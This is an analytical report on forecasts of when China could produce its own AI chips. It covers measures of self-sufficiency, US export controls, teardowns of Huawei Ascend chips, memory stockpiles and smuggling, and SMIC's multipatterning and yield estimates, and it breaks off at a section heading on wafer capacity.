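# Forecasts of when China could make its own AI chips

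## What self-sufficiency would mean, and what an AI chip needs

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. The most capable ones come from a multinational supply chain. The American company Nvidia designs them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, South Korean firms supply most of their memory, and American, Dutch and Japanese firms build the chipmaking machines. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted what China can buy from that supply chain. China is trying to build its own, and banks, research groups, state planners and Chinese executives have forecast when it will succeed.

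Two forecasts that seem to conflict can both be right if they measure different things. Morgan Stanley's *China's AI Accelerators*, a note for investors, forecasts that China's self-sufficiency rate in AI chips will reach 86 percent by 2030. That figure is a share of China's own market. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, compares Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, with Nvidia, which sells to most of the world. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and expects it to remain far behind in 2030. A country that bought only 100 AI chips and made 86 of them itself would be 86 percent self-sufficient by the bank's measure but have almost no computing power.

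### Three meanings of self-sufficiency

*Self-sufficiency by market share* is the share of AI chips bought in China that comes from Chinese suppliers, usually measured by value. This share can rise without any new factories if foreign sellers leave, which the Chinese government can influence. In September 2025, its internet regulator effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

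Measuring by value also makes the Chinese share look larger than measuring by computing power would, because a dollar buys less computing power when spent on a Chinese chip. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the stronger version of Huawei's 2026 AI chip, and about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 gives about 3.4 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar. If, for illustration, China spent 86 percent of its money on the 950DT and 14 percent on the B300, Chinese chips would supply about 64 percent of the computing power it bought.

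*Self-sufficiency by supply chain* is the ability to make AI chips with no foreign dies, memory or machines. This is a much harder goal, and a chip can count as Chinese in the market figures without meeting any of these conditions. China's government set a version of this goal in 2014, calling for a world-leading industry in every part of the semiconductor supply chain by 2030. In February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told China's leader, Xi Jinping, that a network of more than 2,000 companies was working towards self-sufficiency of over 70 percent across the whole semiconductor value chain by 2028, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

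China could average 70 percent self-sufficiency and still depend completely on foreign suppliers for the most important step, and a factory that lacks even one necessary machine can't make chips. Ren's figure also covers semiconductors in general, including the simple chips in cars and appliances, where China is already strong. Read strictly, the goal would also include materials as well as machines. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, expects silicon wafers and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers put on the wafers, to be bottlenecks alongside lithography.

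*Compute parity* means that China produces as much AI computing power as the United States and its suppliers. Output is the number of chips multiplied by the power of each, so China could in principle reach parity by making a very large number of weaker chips. It could also stop relying on foreign suppliers and still be far from parity, if its all-Chinese factories made only a small number of chips with old designs. The output needed for parity keeps rising because American output keeps growing.

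For that reason, the gap is often easier to grasp in years. *Compute lag* measures how many years ago the United States had as much AI computing power as China has now. If China at the end of 2026 had what the United States had in the middle of 2023, its lag would be three and a half years. Forecasters also quote the lag between individual chips in years, but that measure leaves out how many chips each company makes. Epoch AI puts Huawei about four years behind Nvidia in chip performance because Huawei's 950DT has roughly half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

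Many public statements leave "self-sufficiency" undefined. In DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026), Ryu Yongwook of the National University of Singapore said that China wants self-sufficiency but is "nowhere near it", and Tim Rühlig of the European Union Institute for Security Studies said that China may need "a decade or so" to catch up. Both were talking mainly about cutting-edge technology, so their remarks don't conflict with a forecast that Chinese firms will soon dominate sales at home.

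### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip starts as a design. A factory prints the processing part on silicon, another factory makes the memory, and a packaging plant joins the two. China has at least one firm at every step.

| Step | Main Chinese firms | Foreign leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Huawei, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Moore Threads | Nvidia |
| Logic die | SMIC | TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT, XMC | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
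| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | TSMC |
| Lithography machines | Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment | ASML |
| Other chipmaking machines | AMEC, Naura | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, KLA |

**Design.** Huawei designs its Ascend chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon. Chip designers everywhere depend on specialised software, whose main suppliers include the American firms Synopsys and Cadence. In May 2025 the United States used this dependence as leverage by telling the software firms that they needed licences to sell to China. It dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets.

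The **logic die** is the part of an AI chip that does the arithmetic. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, a thin disc usually 30 centimetres across, and one AI chip package holds several dies. Analysts measure a factory's capacity in wafer starts per month (wspm), the number of wafers it begins to process each month. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes logic dies for Huawei. KrASIA's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer* describes reports that SMIC also makes them for other Chinese companies, so Huawei has to compete for the same wafers.

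Each generation of chipmaking technology is called a process node and has a name such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The names no longer match any dimension on the chip, but a smaller number still means that the transistors, the chip's tiny switches, are packed more densely. SMIC calls its successive advanced processes N+2, N+3 and N+4, all in the 7 nm to 5 nm class. By Epoch AI's figures, N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million.

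Much of that difference comes from the wavelength of light used to print the chips, because shorter wavelengths print finer lines. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a wafer coated with photoresist, other machines etch material away or deposit more of it along the pattern, and the factory repeats the cycle layer by layer. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, and only they can print the finest patterns in one exposure. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial seller of EUV machines, and export controls keep it from selling them to China. SMIC has to use multipatterning instead, building up one fine layer from several coarser DUV exposures. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds another chance of misalignment.

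**Yield.** Some dies always fail. The share that works is the yield, and it depends heavily on the size of the die, because a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per unit of area, the chance that a die of area A has none is

yield = e^(−A × D)

In an example from Epoch AI, if 70 percent of a factory's 137-square-millimetre Huawei smartphone dies work, only 12 percent of its dies would work at 800 square millimetres, close to the largest size a lithography machine can print at once. Consistent with this, Huawei went from two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each in its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, to two of about 400 in the Ascend 950. On the example's assumptions, that change alone would raise the yield from about 18 percent to about 35 percent.

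Real yields can be higher than the formula suggests. Designers build in spare circuits and switch off the faulty ones, so a flawed die often still sells as a slower chip. CSIS describes Nvidia doing this with tiny electrical fuses, and the practice is nearly universal in advanced chips.

**Memory.** A logic die sits idle while it waits for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of ordinary memory dies, called DRAM, stacked and placed right beside the logic die, with thousands of short connections between them. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 with the same logic die but two kinds of memory. The 950PR, which Epoch AI thinks uses a cheaper memory close to the kind found in phones, moves 1.6 terabytes a second, while the 950DT moves 4. The slower version is suited to reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data. Faster memory helps far more with writing the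 answer, because the chip has to read the model's stored parameters again and again. CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, is the main prospective source of Chinese HBM.

**Packaging.** The last step is to put the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense wiring, and seal them into one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies and eight memory stacks this way. A failure at this step is expensive because it wastes dies and memory stacks that already worked.

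Analysts disagree about how good China is at advanced packaging, such as the kind TSMC sells as CoWoS. *2026 China AI Chip Industry*, by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, lists it with advanced logic and HBM among the technologies to which China's access is severely constrained. Epoch AI calls packaging a Chinese strength, because Chinese firms have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades and can still import many of the newest bonding machines. Both views could be right if Chinese firms have long experience in ordinary assembly but don't yet do the most advanced kind in large volumes.

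**The machines.** Besides lithography machines, which get most of the attention, a chip factory needs machines that etch and clean wafers, deposit material on them and inspect them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how, between 2022 and 2024, the United States blocked China's access to chips, then to the tools for making them, then to the components Chinese firms would need to build those tools. A Chinese machine with an imported light source or lens therefore only partly solves the supply-chain problem.

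### Counting computing power

AI chips vary widely in speed, so forecasters convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its speed on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work, by the H100's speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second. The Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second, so it counts as about half an H100e.

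The measure covers only theoretical arithmetic performance. It leaves out memory, the network between chips and the software that keeps them in use. Software is a weakness for Huawei. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still could not complete a training run, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. So far, an H100e of Ascend chips has probably been less useful in practice than an H100e of Nvidia chips.

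### The export controls

The main American rules come from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. These are the steps that matter most for the forecasts:

- **October 2022:** BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, defined by their processing power and the speed of their links to other chips, and of the equipment for making advanced chips.
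- **September 2023:** The Netherlands began to require licences for exports of certain advanced chipmaking machines, as Caixin Global (2025) records.
- **October 2023:** BIS tightened the limits to catch the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had adapted for China by slowing their links while leaving most of their processing power intact.
- **December 2024:** In BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the agency announced new controls on HBM and on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List.
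- **May 2025:** BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips would violate American export controls, because it judged that Huawei had broken those controls in developing them.
- **August 2025:** After first requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, the United States approved its sale in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.
- **September 2025:** BIS extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended the rule in November and, in BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.
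- **January 2026:** BIS began to review sales of Nvidia's much stronger H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, and a 25 percent tariff applies when the chips pass through the United States, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains.
- **November 2026:** BIS introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to data centres, anywhere in the world, that rent out significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

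The MATCH Act, still a bill in Congress, would go further by targeting immersion DUV machines, the most precise kind of DUV equipment, and support for those China already has. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to the Chinese outlet People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

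These rules can bring China closer to self-sufficiency in one sense and further from it in another. A ban on Nvidia's chips almost automatically raises Chinese firms' share of their home market but leaves China with less computing power. Letting the H200 in does the reverse. Controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many chips Chinese firms can make, but also give those firms a strong reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers.

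### Why the evidence is indirect

Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes how many AI chips it makes or what share of them work. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* notes that comprehensive data on the pace of the shift to Chinese chips is also unavailable. Huawei and SMIC have an obvious motive to withhold these figures, since both are on the Entity List and a full account of their output would help American officials work out who supplies them.

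Many forecasters estimate chip output from a factory's capacity. They multiply wafers per month by dies per wafer and by yield, then divide by the number of dies in each chip. An error in any of these numbers carries through to the estimate, and yield is usually the least certain. For 2026, Epoch AI instead adds up the memory stocks and supplies that Huawei could draw on and calculates how many chips they would be enough for. Its total is close to what Huawei expects to ship, as reported by the *Wall Street Journal*. This gives the estimate some support, but a company's expectation is not a count of finished chips. The evidence on smuggled memory is weaker still. Epoch AI infers the amount from unusual jumps in the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls the result highly speculative.

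Other forecasts rely on statements of intent. Huawei has published a roadmap with specifications and launch dates, which shows what the company plans but is much less useful for estimating how many chips it can build. State targets and Ren's 70 percent are goals, announced by people with reasons to sound confident. Banks send their projections to investors who are deciding which Chinese chip companies' shares to buy, and the Morgan Stanley note with the 86 percent figure also began the bank's coverage of three of those companies. Reports of Chinese lithography prototypes depend largely on unnamed sources.

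The most direct evidence comes from opening an Ascend package. An engineer can often tell which company made each die and roughly when, but can't tell from one package how many Huawei has built.

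## Foreign parts found in Chinese AI chips: teardowns and shipment records

In a chip teardown, engineers take a finished chip apart to find out what it contains. They open the package, photograph the dies, look for makers' markings and measure the tiny structures on the silicon. The sizes of these structures differ from one factory's process to another's, so they can identify a manufacturer that the seller hasn't named. When Huawei launched a smartphone with a new processor, the Kirin 9030, in late 2025, outside observers disagreed about whether the chip was made on a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved version of SMIC's N+2. Measurements in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), by the Ottawa research firm TechInsights, identified the process as N+3.

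A teardown can show who made an AI chip's logic dies and memory stacks, but not whether every chip sold under the same name has the same parts. Huawei could use one supplier's dies in one batch and another's in the next. To estimate quantities, analysts need shipment records, company accounts or informants in the industry.

### The Ascend 910C

In August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had completed its first analyses of the Ascend 910C, then Huawei's most capable AI chip. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) made the main results public that October. After examining several samples, TechInsights concluded that TSMC had made the logic dies. It also found an older generation of HBM and parts from Samsung and SK Hynix.

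Other examinations had the same result. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis, as quoted by TechPowerUp, wrote that the American government, TechInsights and others had obtained samples of the 910C and its predecessor, the 910B, and that every one contained TSMC dies. Even a few samples can be informative, because if half of all 910Cs had SMIC dies, five chips picked at random would all contain TSMC dies only about 3 percent of the time. But these samples were not random. Chips bought at about the same time may come from the same batch, and the earliest chips sold were the most likely to contain foreign dies.

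By the supply-chain measure of self-sufficiency, the 910Cs that TechInsights opened failed on both logic and memory.

### The dies from TSMC

Huawei got more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). It got them by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through another company, Sophgo, in violation of American export controls. The dies can be used in both the 910B, which needs one, and the 910C, which needs two.

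That supply could account for nearly all the Ascend chips Huawei shipped at the time. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If the rest were all 910Bs, the chips from both years contained about 2 million logic dies. If a fifth of packages failed, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million dies, still fewer than it got from TSMC.

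SMIC did make Ascend dies in those years, and Patel and colleagues include them in their totals. But the number of chips shipped doesn't show that SMIC could have supplied all the dies alone. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. They expected SMIC to have enough capacity by then to replace them, which would leave memory as the main limit on production.

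### The memory stockpile

BIS announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Chinese customers bought as much as they could before then. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month. Its direct shipments totalled 11.4 million stacks, and other suppliers and routes brought the overall total to about 13 million.

The press and American officials had discussed the controls for months, so buyers had plenty of warning. Samsung also had spare memory because it had won little business from the makers of Western AI chips. Patel and colleagues say Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory stacks on to Huawei. According to a summary by TrendForce, CSIS also thinks much of Huawei's stockpile may have come from Samsung before the controls took effect, possibly through shell companies.

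The 13 million figure is widely repeated but seems to come from a single source, SemiAnalysis, which published it in April 2025 and again that September. Epoch AI starts its own calculation from it. The teardowns support the claim that Huawei used Korean memory but don't confirm the amount.

A 910C has 128 GB of memory, in eight stacks of 16 GB each, so the stockpile could supply at most

13 million stacks ÷ 8 stacks per chip ≈ 1.6 million chips

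This is an upper limit because it assumes that Huawei got every stack and that every package worked. Epoch AI instead assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks and that 80 percent of its packages worked. It then subtracts the memory for about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs. Each 910B uses half as much memory as a 910C. The table shows Epoch AI's calculation in 16 GB stacks.

| | Millions of stacks |
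|---|---|
| China's purchases before the controls | 13.0 |
| Huawei's assumed share | 10.4 |
| Used for chips made in late 2024 and 2025, including failures | 7.6 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would fill 350,000 packages, of which about 280,000 would work. This estimate assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks. If it got 70 percent, it had enough left for about 150,000 working chips, and if it got 90 percent, about 410,000. Nobody outside the trade knows the real share, so a forecast of when the stockpile runs out could easily be wrong by several months.

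### Smuggling after the controls

The December 2024 rule requires a licence to ship standalone HBM to China. If the HBM is packaged with a processor and the package's main function is processing, the licence requirement depends on the package's processing power instead. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis alleged that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday were exploiting this exception by sending HBM to China attached to cheap, weak processors. CoAsia distributes Samsung's HBM in Greater China. Faraday is a Taiwanese company that helps customers design chips, and Epoch AI describes it as a Samsung distributor too.

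Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. Its president, Steve Wang, also said that nobody could recover the memory from such a package. More recent reporting describes workshops in Shenzhen recovering it. This undermines Wang's technical claim, but it doesn't show that Faraday took part in smuggling.

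Analysts have tried to estimate the volume of smuggled memory from the two companies' monthly revenue. Epoch AI estimates a normal level for each company and treats any revenue above it as sales of smuggled memory. It converts that revenue into memory at $15 per gigabyte and assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei. By this method, smuggling in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs, raising the number Huawei could make from it in 2026 from 280,000 to 430,000. Smuggling in 2026 adds enough memory for about 80,000 of the newer 950DT.

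Every step of this estimate is open to doubt. A month of high revenue could come from a large legal order, and choosing a normal level is partly a matter of judgement. The estimate also depends heavily on the price of memory. At $15 per gigabyte, a 24 GB stack costs $360. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a Shenzhen broker who said in November 2026 that one unit of HBM3E, a more recent generation of HBM, cost about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The distributors may have received much less than that, but if their prices rose even severalfold, the same revenue would represent far less memory than Epoch AI calculates.

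Patel and colleagues used the same accounts to argue that this trade had ended by September 2025, because the companies' revenue had returned to normal. That inference is just as indirect, and they acknowledged that smugglers could have moved to other suppliers.

The broker's price comes from The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, published in November 2026. Its reporters spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and people familiar with Huawei's supply chain. The article reported that Huawei had told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Both memory makers told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. These statements are compatible with the teardowns, which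 can show who made the memory stacks in a 910C but not which middlemen resold them.

The interviews are better evidence of continued smuggling than a jump in a distributor's revenue, because some of the interviewees took part in it. They provide little evidence of its scale. Stan quotes TechRadar's objection that the report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes or seizures, and The Information itself called the full extent unclear.

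### The unnamed source of the Ascend 950's memory

Huawei says that its 2026 chips use memory of its own design, called HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT. Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that Huawei has not said where or how the memory is made. Memory stacks with Huawei's own names could still contain foreign dies. A teardown could probably identify them, but neither TechInsights nor any other firm appears to have published one for an Ascend 950. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 the source was still unnamed and no Chinese company was making HBM in volume.

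Analysts disagree about what kind of memory the 950PR has. Epoch AI argues that it has LPDDR, the type used in phones, partly because a picture said to show the opened chip has the memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Epoch AI also points out that CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR in early 2026 but very little HBM. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe the 950PR they tested as having 128 GB of HBM, and Huawei's monitoring software labels it that way. Their speed tests can reveal a lot about how the chip works, but not who made its memory. The software label isn't conclusive either, since Huawei could have kept it from older chips.

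Shan and Patel also report that only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks for the 950 series meet Huawei's specifications. Huawei sorts both by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker logic, which helps explain why so many versions of the chip exist. A Chinese manufacturer still learning to make HBM would probably produce many substandard stacks. Smuggled memory could also explain the high rate, because removing stacks from another package often cracks or warps them.

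Epoch AI infers the source of the 950DT's memory by elimination. The chip needs 24 GB stacks of a recent generation, and the stockpile consists largely of 16 GB stacks of the older HBM2E. That leaves new Chinese production and smuggled memory as the possible sources. This reasoning is sound, but the estimated split between the two comes from a supply model that nobody has checked against the chips themselves.

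The share of Huawei's Ascend chips with Chinese memory depends heavily on whether the 950PR uses it. Of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026, about 240,000 (16 percent) would use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 would be 950PRs. If those use Chinese LPDDR, the share with Chinese memory rises to 66 percent.

### Whether the stockpiles have run out

Because of the two stockpiles, Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 overstates what China could make by itself. A forecaster who extrapolates the growth of those years assumes that Chinese suppliers will replace the foreign parts as fast as Huawei uses them up. The first test of that assumption comes in 2026, when Epoch AI expects Huawei to use the last of the stockpiled memory.

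In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that China would run short of foreign HBM by the end of that year. They thought that without more of it, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026, and that Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They dismissed slower memory such as LPDDR as unsuitable for leading AI models. If Epoch AI is right about the 950PR, Huawei used slower memory in that chip anyway, for the part of the work that needs the least bandwidth. A shortage of foreign HBM may therefore first appear as a shift towards weaker chips, while the number of chips keeps growing.

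Prices suggest that memory became scarce during 2026. In September, Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier. That is nearly double the $20,000 Epoch AI had assumed for the chip. The older 910C had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. The sources also said Chinese chipmakers were increasingly buying HBM on the grey market, typically at several times the price elsewhere.

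None of this proves that the stockpile is gone. HBM was scarce worldwide in 2026, so Chinese prices would probably have risen even if Huawei still had plenty. Huawei's request that customers find their own memory for the 960DT is a stronger sign of shortage, but it concerns newer memory than most of Huawei's stockpile. Huawei could be short of HBM3E and still have HBM2E left for more 910Cs.

The price of the 910C is more relevant, because that chip uses the stockpiled memory. It rose more than 20 percent, which is consistent with a shrinking supply, though buyers who couldn't get a 950DT may also have pushed it up. The stockpile probably no longer covers Huawei's needs, but the evidence doesn't show whether it has run out. If Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right, 2027 will be the first year in which Huawei's output depends almost entirely on what Chinese factories can make and what smugglers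 can bring in.

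## Models of SMIC's advanced wafer capacity and yields

When Huawei runs out of dies from TSMC, Chinese factories will have to make the logic dies for every new Ascend chip. So far, SMIC is the only Chinese company that makes them in volume. Teardowns give the size of the dies fairly precisely, but estimates of SMIC's capacity and of its yield each differ by a factor of two or more.

### Printing fine lines without EUV

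The wires in one layer of a chip run side by side, and engineers call the distance from one wire to the next the pitch. The smallest pitch that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is

minimum pitch = 2 × k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k is a factor that can't go below 0.25. The best DUV machines put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. With 193 nm light, the limit is about 71 nm, but in practice factories stay near 80 nm.

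Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut open a Kirin 9030 phone processor and measured the pitch, the distance from one wire to the next. It was 32.5 nm in the lowest wiring layer and 38 and 40 nm in the two layers above it. SMIC reaches these pitches by multiplying the lines after printing them. It prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and etches the original lines away. Two strips of film remain for each printed line, which halves the pitch. A second round halves it again. Starting from 80 nm, one round (double patterning) gives 40 nm and two rounds (quadruple patterning) give 20 nm, so the 40 nm layer is at the limit of double patterning and the 32.5 nm layer needs quadruple patterning.

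This method leaves only long parallel lines, so the factory has to expose the layer again, sometimes more than once, to cut them into separate wires. Every round also adds deposition, etching and cleaning steps, which occupy machines and keep each wafer in the factory longer. Errors also build up. A cut that lands a few nanometres off can sever the wrong wire, and any unevenness in the film makes the wires uneven. In the 32.5 nm layer, Ahmad and Wagner found wires alternating between 21.5 and 24 nm wide, which is consistent with quadruple patterning. TSMC's N6, an older process of nearly the same density, has a pitch of about 40 nm in its finest layers and needs only double patterning.

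| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 108 | Teardown by Ahmad and Wagner |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | Teardown by Ahmad and Wagner |
| SMIC N+4 | 138 | Projection by Ahmad and Wagner |
| SMIC N+5 | 164 | Projection by Ahmad and Wagner |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Epoch AI |

Analysts disagree about how SMIC improved on N+2 to make N+3. According to Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, TechInsights found little improvement in the transistors and attributed the gains to the wiring. But Ahmad and Wagner measured transistor gates 9.5 percent closer together than in N+2, and 9.5 percent shorter standard cells, the small repeated blocks from which designers build logic. Together these changes reduce cell area by about 18 percent. Both groups agree that N+3 is less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process.

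N+4 could match that 5 nm process, which TSMC brought to market in 2020. Ahmad and Wagner expect it to need quadruple patterning in at least one more wiring layer. They consider each change plausible, but expect the step to N+4 to take longer, cost more and leave less room for error than the step to N+3. N+5 would require moving the power connections to the back of the wafer, which SMIC has not yet done in any product. CSIS is less hopeful and expects that without EUV, SMIC will stay at 7 nm, or "perhaps a flawed 5 nm", for many years.

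### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

Multipatterning hurts large dies most. In the formula yield = e^(−A × D), doubling the area squares the yield: 50 percent becomes 25. Epoch AI's example, in which 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, implies a defect density of

D = −ln(0.70) / 1.37 ≈ 0.26 defects per cm²

The 70 percent is an assumption, so everything that follows from it is illustrative. The number of whole dies on a wafer of diameter d is roughly πd²/4A − πd/√(2A), where the second term removes the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer, the two formulas give:

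| Die area | Example | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | Kirin phone chip | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| 400 mm² | Ascend 950 | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| 665 mm² | Ascend 910C | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| 800 mm² | Near the largest printable | 65 | 12% | 8 |

Each chip uses two logic dies, and SMIC gets enough working dies from one wafer for 7 of the older 910C or 25 of the newer 950. Although each 950 has 40 percent less logic silicon than a 910C, the total area of working silicon per wafer more than doubles.

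Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the move to smaller dies. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) treats the same approach, using advanced packaging to join small dies that yield reasonably well, as a possible way for China to make up for its older processes. The drawback is less processing power. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* points out that the 950 has less than the 910C and suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make powerful AI chips at scale. These readings are compatible, since a company that could get good yields from 665-square-millimetre dies would have had little reason to shrink them.

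With the same assumptions, 20,000 wafers a month can be converted into chips per year. If 80 percent of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes, the result for the Ascend 950 is

20,000 × 12 × 50 ÷ 2 × 0.8 ≈ 4.8 million chips

For the 910C it is only about 1.35 million. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that SMIC needed at most 20,000 wafers a month to make "millions of Ascend die per month". That can't be right for the dies Huawei was using then, because 20,000 wafers would yield only 1.6 million of them even if every die worked. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives the claim as several million chips a year, which is much closer to what that many wafers could produce.

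### Published estimates of yield

The best-known yield figures for Huawei's AI chips come from two people with knowledge of the matter, cited in a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that Wccftech quotes. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, add that the higher yield made the Ascend line profitable for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for 60 percent. TrendForce had earlier summarised a less favourable leak, which blamed SMIC's lack of lithography machines. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* relays Bloomberg's reporting on Cambricon, Huawei's main Chinese rival in AI chips. Morgan Stanley's figure comes from a model and became public when a social media user posted part of a note, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

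| Date of the yield | Chip or die | Yield | Type of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Huawei's latest AI chips | 20% | Leak | Wccftech |
| Late 2024 | Ascend 910C | About 20% | Leak | TrendForce |
| Late 2024 | Ascend 910B | About 50% | Leak | TrendForce |
| February 2025 | Ascend 910C | Close to 40% | Leak | Tsai and Li |
| End of 2025 | SMIC's AI chips | 30% | Model | Wccftech |
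| Late 2025 | Cambricon's largest dies | About 20% | Press report | Tom's Hardware |

"Yield" probably doesn't mean the same thing in every row. The 910B and 910C use the same kind of die, so their die yields should be similar. But if a factory put two untested dies into each 910C, and each die had a 50 percent chance of working, both would work only 25 percent of the time. If 80 percent of packages were then assembled successfully, the final yield would be 20 percent, which matches the leaked figure for the 910C. This may be a coincidence, since chipmakers normally test dies before packaging them. Even so, a 20 percent yield for finished chips could come from a much better manufacturing process than a 20 percent yield for dies.

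The reports attribute the 910C figures to SMIC's N+2 process, but every 910C that TechInsights is known to have opened contained TSMC dies. Some of the improvement from 20 to 40 percent could therefore have come from better dies made in Taiwan. The Cambricon figure, which is at the bottom of the range, avoids this problem because SMIC makes those chips on N+2.

If 20 and 40 percent are both yields for 665-square-millimetre dies, they imply defect densities of 0.24 and 0.14 per square centimetre. At those densities, the 400-square-millimetre dies of the Ascend 950 would yield between 38 and 58 percent. SMIC makes those dies on N+3, whose extra patterning steps could easily lower the yield. A Korean press report copied on the forum SemiWiki gave SMIC's 5 nm process an expected yield of around 30 percent and an expected price about 50 percent above TSMC's.

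### How many wafers SMIC can start

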